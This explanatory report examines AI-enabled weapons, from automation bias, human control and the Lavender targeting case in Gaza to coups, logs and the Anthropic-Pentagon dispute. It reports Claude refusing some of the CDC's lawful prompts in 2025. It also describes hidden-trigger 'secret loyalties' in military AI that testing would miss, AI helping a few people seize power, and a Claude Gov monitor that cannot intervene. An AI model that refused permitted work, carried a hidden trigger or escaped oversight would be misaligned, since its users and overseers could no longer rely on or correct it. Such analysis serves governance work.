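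Crews need that practice because real errors may be rare. An officer who reviews 50 recommendations a day from a tool that errs once in 1,000 will see one mistake every 20 days on average, and may never learn that it was a mistake. In a simulator, an instructor can present 20 mistakes in an afternoon and explain each one afterwards. The number should vary between sessions, because crews who always train with an error-prone tool may learn to reject sound recommendations.

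Certification should test the same skill. A crew that can work the controls but accepts most planted errors is not ready to use the weapon. CNAS recommends that anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon know how it is likely to perform, what the target is and whether civilians may be in the area. An examiner could test this by giving a crew a map, a weather forecast and an order to attack, then asking whether the attack is within the weapon's limits.

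Commanders need this training too, because they set the search area, the number of reviewers and the pace of operations. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would come from senior officers' decisions, even if no individual operator showed automation bias.

Refresher training has to keep up with both fading skills and changing software. If the weapon gets a new AI model every month, an operator certified last year may have trained on a version with different weaknesses. An army could tie each certificate to a software version and require a short retest when an update changes what the weapon can recognise or what the crew sees.

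### Meaningful control or appropriate judgment?

States and researchers disagree about how much human involvement these controls should guarantee. Many favour "meaningful human control", while the US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". States have not yet agreed on the wording in treaty talks.

The best argument for the American standard is that the right form of human involvement depends on the weapon. In CNAS's view, a person need only make a deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack, and the weapon may then complete the remaining steps within set limits. Requiring a person to supervise every step would rule out weapons like the CBU-105, and might push commanders towards unguided bombs that kill more civilians. US diplomats have also argued, in a statement quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, that an operator can control a weapon without exercising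 judgement, for example by "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes".

Supporters of meaningful human control can accept that example, since few would call the button press meaningful. Their strongest argument is that "appropriate" has no fixed minimum and can be interpreted to allow whatever an army already does. Bode shows how this may happen. States have used automated air defences for decades, and the way they use them has shaped what counts as enough control. If they keep accepting a two-second decision as human control, it may become the normal standard for other weapons.

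Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which comes from confidence in its design and testing. This distinction helps explain the disagreement, because the American position relies more on indirect control. That reliance is reasonable for a weapon like CAPTOR, whose users could predict what it would attack, but much harder to defend for a munition that searches a town, because nobody can predict at launch what will match its target profile.

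The gap between the standards may narrow. In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies some of what that requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop, and give operators adequate monitoring data. A strict reading could exclude a munition designed to keep searching after it loses its link. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so officials might prefer a looser reading.

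### The approver who takes the blame

Critics object that a human approver may serve mainly as someone to blame. In 2019, the researcher M. C. Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, cites her paper. An officer who has 73 seconds to check each target fits the description. If a strike kills a family, the record will include the officer's approval, but may not include who decided that 73 seconds was enough.

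One reply is to extend responsibility to the people who created those conditions. Schraagen compares blaming the last person in the process to blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by the way the hospital was organised. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), from the engineering association IEEE, seeks to identify human responsibility across a system's life cycle. CNAS would have investigators look for faulty design, inadequate testing and poor training as well as operator error. But hundreds of people may contribute to a targeting process, and each can blame somebody else. Spreading responsibility helps only if investigators can connect particular people to particular decisions, such as setting the size of the search area.

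Defenders of human approval can also reply that an imperfect check is better than none. In the earlier example, an officer who judged each alert independently cut the false targets from 495 to 114. Removing that officer to avoid unfair blame would expose more people to mistaken attack. But the benefit disappears if the officer approves everything, and commanders may then wrongly assume from the signature that somebody has checked.

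An army can test whether its officers' approval is a real check by planting errors in exercises, as in trials with crews, and by finding out whether officers who refuse targets suffer for it. If officers cannot catch obvious errors in the time available, or cannot refuse targets without harming their careers, the army should send them targets more slowly or stop calling their approval human control.

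## How can commanders and governments abuse AI-enabled weapons?

Commanders and governments can abuse AI-enabled weapons in four main ways. They can order attacks on protected people, set targeting thresholds so loose that they should expect unlawful harm, turn military systems on their own population, or use those systems to seize or keep power. The best-documented case is Israel's use of the targeting software Lavender in Gaza, though people still dispute whether it was abuse. An AI-enabled coup is still hypothetical.

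### Four forms of abuse

Ordering an attack on protected people takes little technical work. A commander can load a target profile that matches ambulances, or draw a munition's search area around a market. The weapon then works as the commander intended, so the abuse will not show up in its accuracy figures. The clearest evidence of such attacks involves drones that people steer, like those Human Rights Watch investigated in Kherson. The closest case involving a weapon that may have chosen its own target is the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, but the published evidence does not show what the attackers believed about the petrol station there.

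A commander can add civilians to a target list without naming any of them, by lowering the score at which software marks someone as a target. Suppose the software scores every man in a city by how likely he is to be a fighter. Of the 4,000 men who score above 90, 3,600 are fighters. Another 6,000 score between 70 and 90, but only half of them are fighters. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 increases the number of targets from 4,000 to 10,000 and the number of men wrongly marked from 400 to 3,400. The share of targets who are not fighters rises from 10 to 34 per cent, but the file for each strike still contains a name and a score.

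A government can turn a military system on its own population by changing the list of people the system looks for. For example, an army might build a network of cameras and drones to find insurgents abroad, and a ministry might later load it with photographs of opposition organisers. People plotting a coup need to control a few places, such as the presidential palace and the main broadcaster, and AI-enabled weapons might let them take those places with fewer accomplices.

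### What officers said about Lavender

The fullest account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine published that April with the Hebrew news site Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved with AI targeting.

The officers said the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes in earlier wars, after a long check of each one. On October 7, 2023, militants led by Hamas killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. The army then decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target for assassination, whatever their rank. Analysts knew little about the junior members, so they turned to Lavender, which gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. About two weeks into the war, analysts checked several hundred of its selections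 by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. According to the officers, the army then approved using Lavender's lists without a full check of each name.

| Measure | Reported figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| People marked, at the peak | 37,000 | Four officers |
| Error rate | About 10 per cent | Officers citing the army's own sample |
| Review of each junior target | About 20 seconds | One officer, describing personal practice |
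| Civilian deaths allowed per junior target | Up to 15 or 20 | Two officers, who gave different limits |
| Civilian deaths allowed per senior commander | More than 100, on several occasions | Two officers |

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but +972 Magazine did not establish how many of the marked people the army attacked. One officer could approve the whole list in about 17 twelve-hour shifts at 20 seconds per person, but would need more than 500 shifts at ten minutes per person.

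The true error rate may have been higher than 10 per cent. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, under constant pressure to find more. A sample drawn at one threshold does not measure the error rate at a lower one. The software also began to mark police officers and civil defence workers when the army broadened its definition of a Hamas operative. The 20-second review would not have caught most of these mistakes, because its purpose was to confirm that the target was male. B. said a common error occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son or brother, who would also have passed that check.

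Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man came home. Three officers said the air force then used only unguided bombs against junior members, to save the more expensive precision weapons.

The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two, but others said that automatic approval of Lavender's lists began at about the time this officer thought the bombing ended. They may have served in different units. This inconsistency makes it hard to estimate how many strikes relied on Lavender alone.

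### Israel's denial and later investigations

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives required analysts to verify each target independently, and that officers assessed the expected civilian harm for each strike. It also denied using any AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist.

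That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, according to footage obtained by +972 Magazine. In it, the head of an Israeli military intelligence AI centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. But he also stressed that people made the decisions, and he spoke before the war, so the lecture doesn't show how carefully analysts checked names once it began.

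In *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley and colleagues (2024) investigated the wider bombing campaign for the New York Times, using dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. They found that at 1 p.m. on October 7, Israel's military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even against the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit on expected civilian deaths rarely reached ten.

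On October 8, a second order set a daily cap of 500 on the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger. The leadership removed that cap two days later. Without a daily cap, a limit on each strike does little to limit the total. Twenty civilians for each of 37,000 targets would be 740,000 people, almost a third of Gaza's population. Rules about individual strikes would not have prevented that total, though it was never a forecast.

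Kingsley's findings on Lavender itself support only part of the earlier account. Three officers said their units treated a man as a confirmed militant if Lavender listed him. In other units, officers confirmed a target only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The military told the newspaper that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

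Kingsley also described how officers often estimated the number of civilians in a building:

expected civilians = residents before the war × share of the area's phones still in use

In November 2023 the Israeli air force hit a house in Gaza City where 16 people had lived before the war. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. If a fifth of the phones in the area were still in use, the formula would have put about three people in the house. Two survivors said 52 people were inside, because relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 died. American officers warned that month that the estimates were badly inaccurate, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to check more often with drones. According to internal military assessments, little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. The military did tighten other rules, and from November 5 officers needed special permission to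 endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat.

In September 2026, Abraham and Szor (2026) presented *‘NAZA’*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They concluded that Israel killed civilians deliberately, as a matter of policy. The film is not fully independent of the 2024 investigation, because Abraham also wrote that investigation and some of the testimony had appeared in earlier articles. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that the film treats a partial view of the targeting chain as the whole, and that intelligence and casualty estimates were only inputs to commanders' decisions. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, likewise doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions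 they described.

Israeli military data indicate that five out of six Palestinians killed by May 2025 were civilians, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*. That figure covers every kind of attack, so it does not show what part AI played in the deaths. RUSI, a London defence think tank, concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It added that outsiders cannot fully check reports about the IDF's AI systems unless the IDF gives them access.

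### Misuse, abuse by policy, or neither?

The case for misuse by analysts depends on the gap between the army's written rules and what some units did. The directives required an independent check, but Kingsley found that checking varied from unit to unit. One of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed. If commanders really would have overruled officers who relied on Lavender alone, then those officers may have cut corners under pressure, and automation bias may have made that easier. But analysts who follow an approved procedure are not misusing the software, and the officers said that checking that a target was male was the official protocol and that commanders essentially asked them to treat Lavender's choices as orders.

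On the second reading, the people who set the rules were responsible. They raised the civilian limit within hours of the Hamas attack, knew from their own sample that Lavender made errors, and demanded more targets when the lists ran short. Emelie Andersin argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that, if the reports are correct, it was unlawful to keep using a system with known flaws and no safeguards against them when civilian deaths were foreseeable.

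Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI supplied targets the army lacked and gave each strike its own legal justification, even though the strikes together killed on an enormous scale. Two days into the war, the chief of staff reportedly told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the air force had hit 1,500 targets and that the army did not have 5,000 approved. Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and demanded more bombing. Ben Daniel's objection does not depend on errors, because a more accurate Lavender could still have produced thousands of lawful-looking strikes on family homes.

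Israel's defenders can argue that it was neither. An army may lawfully attack a member of an organised armed group at home, and the law sets no maximum number of civilian deaths. Hamas operated among civilians, which all six officers Abraham interviewed acknowledged to some degree. Israel's leaders also feared an invasion from Lebanon, which might have made even a junior fighter seem a more valuable target than in earlier wars. On this view, the limit of 20 determined which officers could approve a strike, and they still had to judge whether each strike was proportionate. In a statement carried by the NZ Herald, the IDF also says its tools have "minimised collateral damage".

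This defence is plausible as a reading of the law but weaker on the facts. Officers told +972 Magazine that nobody weighed the value of each junior target against the expected harm. The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Kingsley reports that tracing the phones of a building's other residents could take more than an hour, but an army usually has that much time when the target is a low-ranking man at home for the night.

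If the officers' accounts are accurate, abuse by policy is the best explanation, though some analysts may also have misused the software. The policymakers need not have wanted civilians to die. They had the information that should have made them stop, and better briefings would probably not have changed their decision. The evidence is strongest on the limits on civilian harm, because the Times verified the orders with officers and the military acknowledges that its rules changed. The claim that the army approved Lavender's lists wholesale relies on a few anonymous witnesses, and the IDF denies it.

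### Facial recognition at a checkpoint

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and compares that set with those made from photographs in a database. The people who run the software choose which photographs go into the database and how similar two sets must be to count as a match.

Soldiers at a checkpoint can use facial recognition to find the commander of a rocket unit, which is a lawful purpose, but police can use the same software to find people who organised a labour strike. Adding someone to the watchlist takes only a photograph and doesn't require retraining the model. As Andersin points out, the software can identify someone but can't determine whether that person is a civilian or a fighter who has surrendered. Whether its use is lawful therefore depends heavily on who is on the watchlist and what happens after a match.

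There is evidence of this kind of surveillance in Gaza. In November 2023 the UN's humanitarian office reported that displaced Palestinians had to show identity papers and undergo what appeared to be a facial scan. Andersin's article for the Lieber Institute also cites New York Times reporting on a programme run by an Israeli intelligence unit. Its tools included Google Photos, which could pick faces out of crowds and drone footage. Whistleblowers said the programme wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants and that soldiers arrested and interrogated some of them.

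Even a rare error affects many people at a busy checkpoint. If 200,000 people pass through and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000, soldiers will stop 200 people by mistake. They can release those people after questioning, but an air strike based on a false match would be irreversible. Andersin warns that false matches could have legal consequences if the data also feed targeting systems, but describes a link to Lavender only as a possibility.

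Israel's scans of civilians in Gaza may have been unlawful, even though it had a lawful reason to look for Hamas fighters there. Andersin argues that forcing civilians to submit to the scans could breach the Fourth Geneva Convention's ban on coercing protected people to obtain information. Gaza is not, however, an example of a state turning a military system on its own citizens.

Within its own country, a government might compare faces in an army drone's footage of a protest with the national database of identity photographs. It could then arrest the people it recognised without firing a shot, and this might deter others from protesting. If the drone was armed, the same match could also guide an attack.

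### Soldiers can refuse

*AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the research group Forethought's report on the subject, notes that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. They need soldiers to use force for them, and those soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, warn the intended victims or stay in their barracks. A leader who expects this may never give the order.

Soldiers can refuse a leader's orders, but AI-enabled weapons could remove that restraint. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to them alone. For example, a president might insist that military drones accept orders signed with the president's own digital key, even if the general staff objects. With enough of these drones, the president would no longer need soldiers' consent to use force.

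A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. If each of n people independently has a probability p of warning someone, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 per cent, a plot that needs 500 soldiers has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs five technicians has a 95 per cent chance. These figures are only illustrative, because real soldiers influence one another and so don't decide independently.

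Davidson and colleagues also describe secret loyalties. Whoever builds a system could train it to behave lawfully until it receives a hidden signal, and then to obey one person. Ordinary testing would probably miss this. If the signal is a six-digit code, testing 30,000 different codes has only a 3 per cent chance of finding it. A fleet of drones that all ran the compromised software would be like a battalion in which every soldier was disloyal. A defence minister who ordered such a loyalty would be committing abuse. A supplier who used the signal to take over the drones after delivery, when its authority over them had ended, would be engaging in malicious use.

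Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* also warns that a few people might gain exclusive access to AI powerful enough to help them seize power, for example by disabling the computer networks of forces loyal to the government. The report considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the people most likely to attempt such a coup, including in established democracies. These are all forecasts rather than accounts of past coups.

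### Would soldiers really refuse?

One reply to this argument is that soldiers often obey. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the army replaced him and other officers carried out the crackdown. Abraham's witnesses took part in the bombing, though some had misgivings, and spoke to reporters only later. One said the machine "did it coldly" and that this made the killing easier. People in the chain of command are therefore a weaker safeguard than the argument sometimes implies, particularly if each sees only a score and a voice recording.

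But a coup can fail even if only some soldiers refuse orders. In August 1991, members of the elite Soviet unit Alpha balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Soldiers may also be more willing to kill foreigners after a massacre than to fire on people in their own capital. The conduct of officers in Gaza is therefore an imperfect guide to what an army would do in a coup.

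Another reply is that engineers can build machines to refuse unlawful orders. Such a machine might be more dependable than a conscript, because nobody can threaten its family. But whoever controls the software updates might remove this rule from the whole fleet at once. Relying on machines is also risky for the leader. A reader commenting on Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI, and that few people would be left who could control it if it acted for itself.

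The most practical objection today is that these weapons still need many people to charge batteries, load explosives, repair aircraft and supply fuel. Current drones also cannot occupy a ministry or run a tax office. However, most of these workers do not know in advance what a weapon will attack, so they may be unable to refuse until after the attack. Software can also reduce the number of people who do know. With Maven, a targeting cell of 20 people matched the output of one that had needed more than 2,000.

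The need for support staff therefore does more to stop anyone from keeping power than from seizing it. Plotters might carry out a coup in one night, with drones that mechanics had prepared for an ordinary exercise. To stay in power, they would need those mechanics to keep working for months, unless machines could do the mechanics' work too.

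## What can restrain abuse by those in authority?

The people who might abuse an AI-enabled weapon usually control it, and often control its safeguards too. A commander who wants to attack protesters can order technicians to remove a limit on the weapon's search area, and a minister can dismiss the inspector who objects. A restraint therefore needs an enforcer whom the abuser cannot command, replace or deceive. Records, second signatures, criminal law, software that refuses unlawful orders and suppliers' terms of use can all help, but a determined government can bypass each of them.

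### Records that investigators can trust

Suppose a loitering munition hits civilian cars at a roadblock. An investigator trying to tell misuse from abuse needs a log that records at least the inputs, the model version, the recommendation, who approved it and the time.

| What the log holds | Entry that suggests misuse | Entry that suggests abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the camera image | A dark, blurred image | A clear image of a crowd |
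| Model version and target profile | The approved version | A profile that somebody changed that morning to include civilian cars |
| Recommendation | "Armoured vehicle", with high confidence | "No match", which the officer overrode |
| Approver | The crew member on duty | A senior officer who does not normally approve strikes |
| Time | Approval four seconds after the alert | Approval after a long discussion |

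No single entry proves abuse, since a senior officer may have good reasons to step in. But a changed profile, a clear image and a long discussion would together be hard to explain as a mistake.

The log should also record changes to settings such as the targeting threshold, because when the policy itself is abusive, each strike may look routine. Such a log could have settled much of the argument about Lavender, including whether 20-second reviews were one officer's habit or normal practice.

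A tamper-evident log does not stop people from altering entries, but it reveals that they have done so. The software puts each entry through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single character changes. Each code also depends on the one before it:

code for entry n = hash(entry n, code for entry n − 1)

Altering entry 40 therefore changes code 40 and every later code. A commander who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the software has to send the latest code, perhaps every hour, to somebody outside the chain of command, such as a military court or a parliamentary auditor. The code does not reveal the entries, so the army can share it without disclosing secrets.

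Enforcement falls to inspectors, prosecutors and courts, who can do it only if they can read the log. The record can be of limited use, as with Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security agencies. A monitor scores the risk of each prompt, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This protects military secrets, but outsiders learn about a suspicious prompt only if the government tells them.

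Logs can also be incomplete or false. A general can give the real order by telephone, where it isn't logged. An officer can record a crowd of protesters as "insurgents", and the hash chain will preserve that false entry.

### A second signature

Dual authorisation requires two people to agree before a weapon can be used. In the best-known example, two American nuclear missile officers must turn their keys together. This guards against a rogue officer but not against the president, who has sole authority to order a launch. The officers are required to check that the order is authentic, but not to judge whether it is wise.

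Requiring a second officer to approve the use of an AI-enabled weapon does little to prevent abuse if the commander can choose that officer. Suppose any officer has a 30 per cent chance of refusing a particular unlawful order. With one approver, the chance that the order is blocked is 30 per cent. With two who decide independently, it is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. But a commander who can choose the second approver will choose somebody loyal, who is unlikely to refuse, so the chance will stay close to 30 per cent.

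Separation of duties makes abuse harder by giving different offices different parts of the job. One might write target profiles, another approve strikes and a third keep the log. Engineers can build this division into the weapon. A munition could store the digital keys of two offices and reject any new target profile that lacked both signatures, so a commander who wanted to attack protesters could not load a new profile with the help of only a few technicians. The two-signature rule would also thwart a president who wanted drones to obey a single personal key.

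The Pentagon already applies a similar principle to its suppliers. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test a new Claude model before the Pentagon uses it, and Anthropic neither conducts nor supervises those tests. An equivalent check on the Pentagon would need a second office whose head the defence secretary could not dismiss.

Armies have good reasons to resist requiring a rival office's consent, since a commander may lose a battle while waiting for it and an air defence crew may have only seconds to act. Second signatures make most sense for rare decisions that can wait an hour, such as changing a target profile, raising the limit on civilian deaths or using a military weapon inside the country. Even then, they would not stop a government whose leaders all agreed. Israel's military leadership raised its limits on civilian deaths within hours of the Hamas attack, and a second office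 might well have signed too.

### What a commander should have known

Criminal law can punish abuse, and the prospect of prison may deter some of it. A commander who orders an attack on civilians is criminally liable, and under the doctrine of command responsibility, so is one who gave no order but let subordinates commit the crime.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), states the test for holding military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by their forces. The commander must have had effective command or control over the forces, and must have known, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that they were committing or about to commit crimes. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, punish them or refer them for investigation. Finally,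 the crimes must have resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

"Should have known" means that a commander cannot escape liability by avoiding the evidence. Suppose a unit's log shows that officers have begun to approve targets that the software labels as civilian. A commander who read the log and did nothing had knowledge. One who never opened it, despite complaints about the strikes, may still have missed what a competent commander would have found. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a somewhat narrower test, which required that information giving notice of possible crimes was available to the commander. The Rome Statute sets a higher bar for civilian superiors, such as ministers, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

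Prosecutors find it hard to convict commanders for their troops' crimes. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, over murders, rapes and pillage by troops he had sent to the Central African Republic. Two years later its appeals judges acquitted him, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country.

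National courts are supposed to handle most enforcement, but governments rarely prosecute their own leaders. When they fail to do so, the International Criminal Court (ICC) can step in if it has jurisdiction. It issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin in 2023 and Benjamin Netanyahu in 2024, but it has no police and depends on states to arrest suspects.

### Does AI open a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some killings by autonomous weapons. He reasoned that the programmers could not predict what the weapon would do, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes the result as a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of an attack.

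The legal doctrine of command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot commit one because it has no intent. If a drone targets a bus without human direction and its crew acted honestly, there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for.

People usually argue that a drone is a weapon, so the law should look at whoever launched it. This works well for abuse, because a commander who loads a profile of protesters' cars intends the deaths even if software picks out each car. It works less well for carelessness, because the ICC generally requires intent and knowledge, which for a consequence includes awareness that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Someone who only took a bad risk may therefore escape conviction there, although the Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness in cases about attacks on civilians.

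Measured error rates could narrow this gap. If an army knows that a tenth of the people on a list are not fighters and it attacks 100 of them without further checks, the chance of hitting only fighters is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A prosecutor could argue that whoever approved the policy knew it would kill civilians, even if nobody knew which names were wrong. The defence would reply that the army aimed each attack at a person it believed to be a fighter. International courts have not settled how far such statistical knowledge counts.

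Responsibility can also be hard to trace when an engineer knows the error rate, a general sets the threshold and an officer approves the target. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical systems can show that somebody authorised an AI agent to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. The paper proposes a register that ties each AI system to identified legal persons. For weapons, this would be a useful addition to the log, because the general could no longer claim that nobody was responsible for the threshold. When abuse is deliberate, though, the law already defines the crime, and the gaps are mostly in evidence and enforcement.

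### Weapons that refuse unlawful orders

Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and some researchers want to give software an equivalent. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors set out the best-known proposal, law-following AI, in 2025. They argue that engineers should design AI agents used in high-stakes settings, such as government, to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them. They would give the agents themselves a legal duty to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They think this is now feasible because language models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so programmers no longer need to translate each law into code.

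The proposal that AI refuse abusive orders mainly concerns agents that work on computers. A munition's image classifier cannot understand an order, so the check would have to be in the software that plans missions. If asked to plan an attack on protesters, that software would decline, log the request and perhaps refer it to a military lawyer. Engineers build in this restraint beforehand through training and testing, so it does not depend on anyone having the courage to refuse when the order comes.

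A serious problem is that AI built to refuse unlawful orders may also refuse lawful ones. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. On a battlefield, such a refusal could get soldiers killed. Because clearly unlawful orders should be rare, mistaken refusals could also outnumber correct ones. Commanders would soon demand an override, which anyone planning a crime could also use.

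Legal judgement in battle depends heavily on facts. A hospital is normally protected, but it can lose that protection if fighters attack from it and ignore a warning to stop. If the commander is the software's only source of information about the fighters, the software must either rely on the commander's word or refuse a possibly lawful attack. Limiting refusals to obviously unlawful orders reduces this difficulty. After border police killed nearly 50 Arab civilians at Kafr Qasim in 1956, an Israeli court described a manifestly unlawful order as one over which a black flag flies. But most of the Gaza strikes that officers described had a named target and an arguable military purpose, so software that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would probably have allowed them.

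The hardest objection is about who writes the software's rules. If the government writes them, it can tell the software that a disputed practice is lawful, or retrain it after a refusal. Requiring a second, independent office to sign updates would help. If the supplier writes them, a private company gains a say over military operations.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That last possibility was central to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

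That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum that ordered faster adoption of AI and required "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) called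 the threats contradictory, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. In early March he made the designation formal under two laws. Congress wrote the older law to deal with adversaries who might sabotage or subvert national security systems.

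The government's main argument is democratic: voters elect a president, who commands the armed forces within laws that Congress makes, and nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the government's position, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a mission-critical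 system.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company knew its model's failures better than its customers did. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

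Of Anthropic's two limits, the one on autonomous weapons was largely a precaution against misuse, like a manufacturer's warning that a product is not approved for a certain use. The one on surveillance was closer to a restraint on abuse, though it also covered conduct that the law might permit.

Pentagon officials said the disputed uses were already not permitted, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities*. If so, accepting the limits would have restricted the department little. But the claim is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons. In May, the government's lawyer gave a better reason for rejecting the limits when she told an appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

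### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under the older law, along with the ban across federal agencies and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process.

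Much of Lin's reasoning concerned what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. Michael had warned in March that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The evidence showed that the company could not access, change or switch off a model once it was delivered, and the government relied instead on the risk that a future version might be "poisoned". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

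On September 25, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and held that the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. That risk comes from building refusals into a model, but the restrictions at issue were contractual.

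Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November, with the case still open, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Unless that happens, the designation that the panel upheld keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain.

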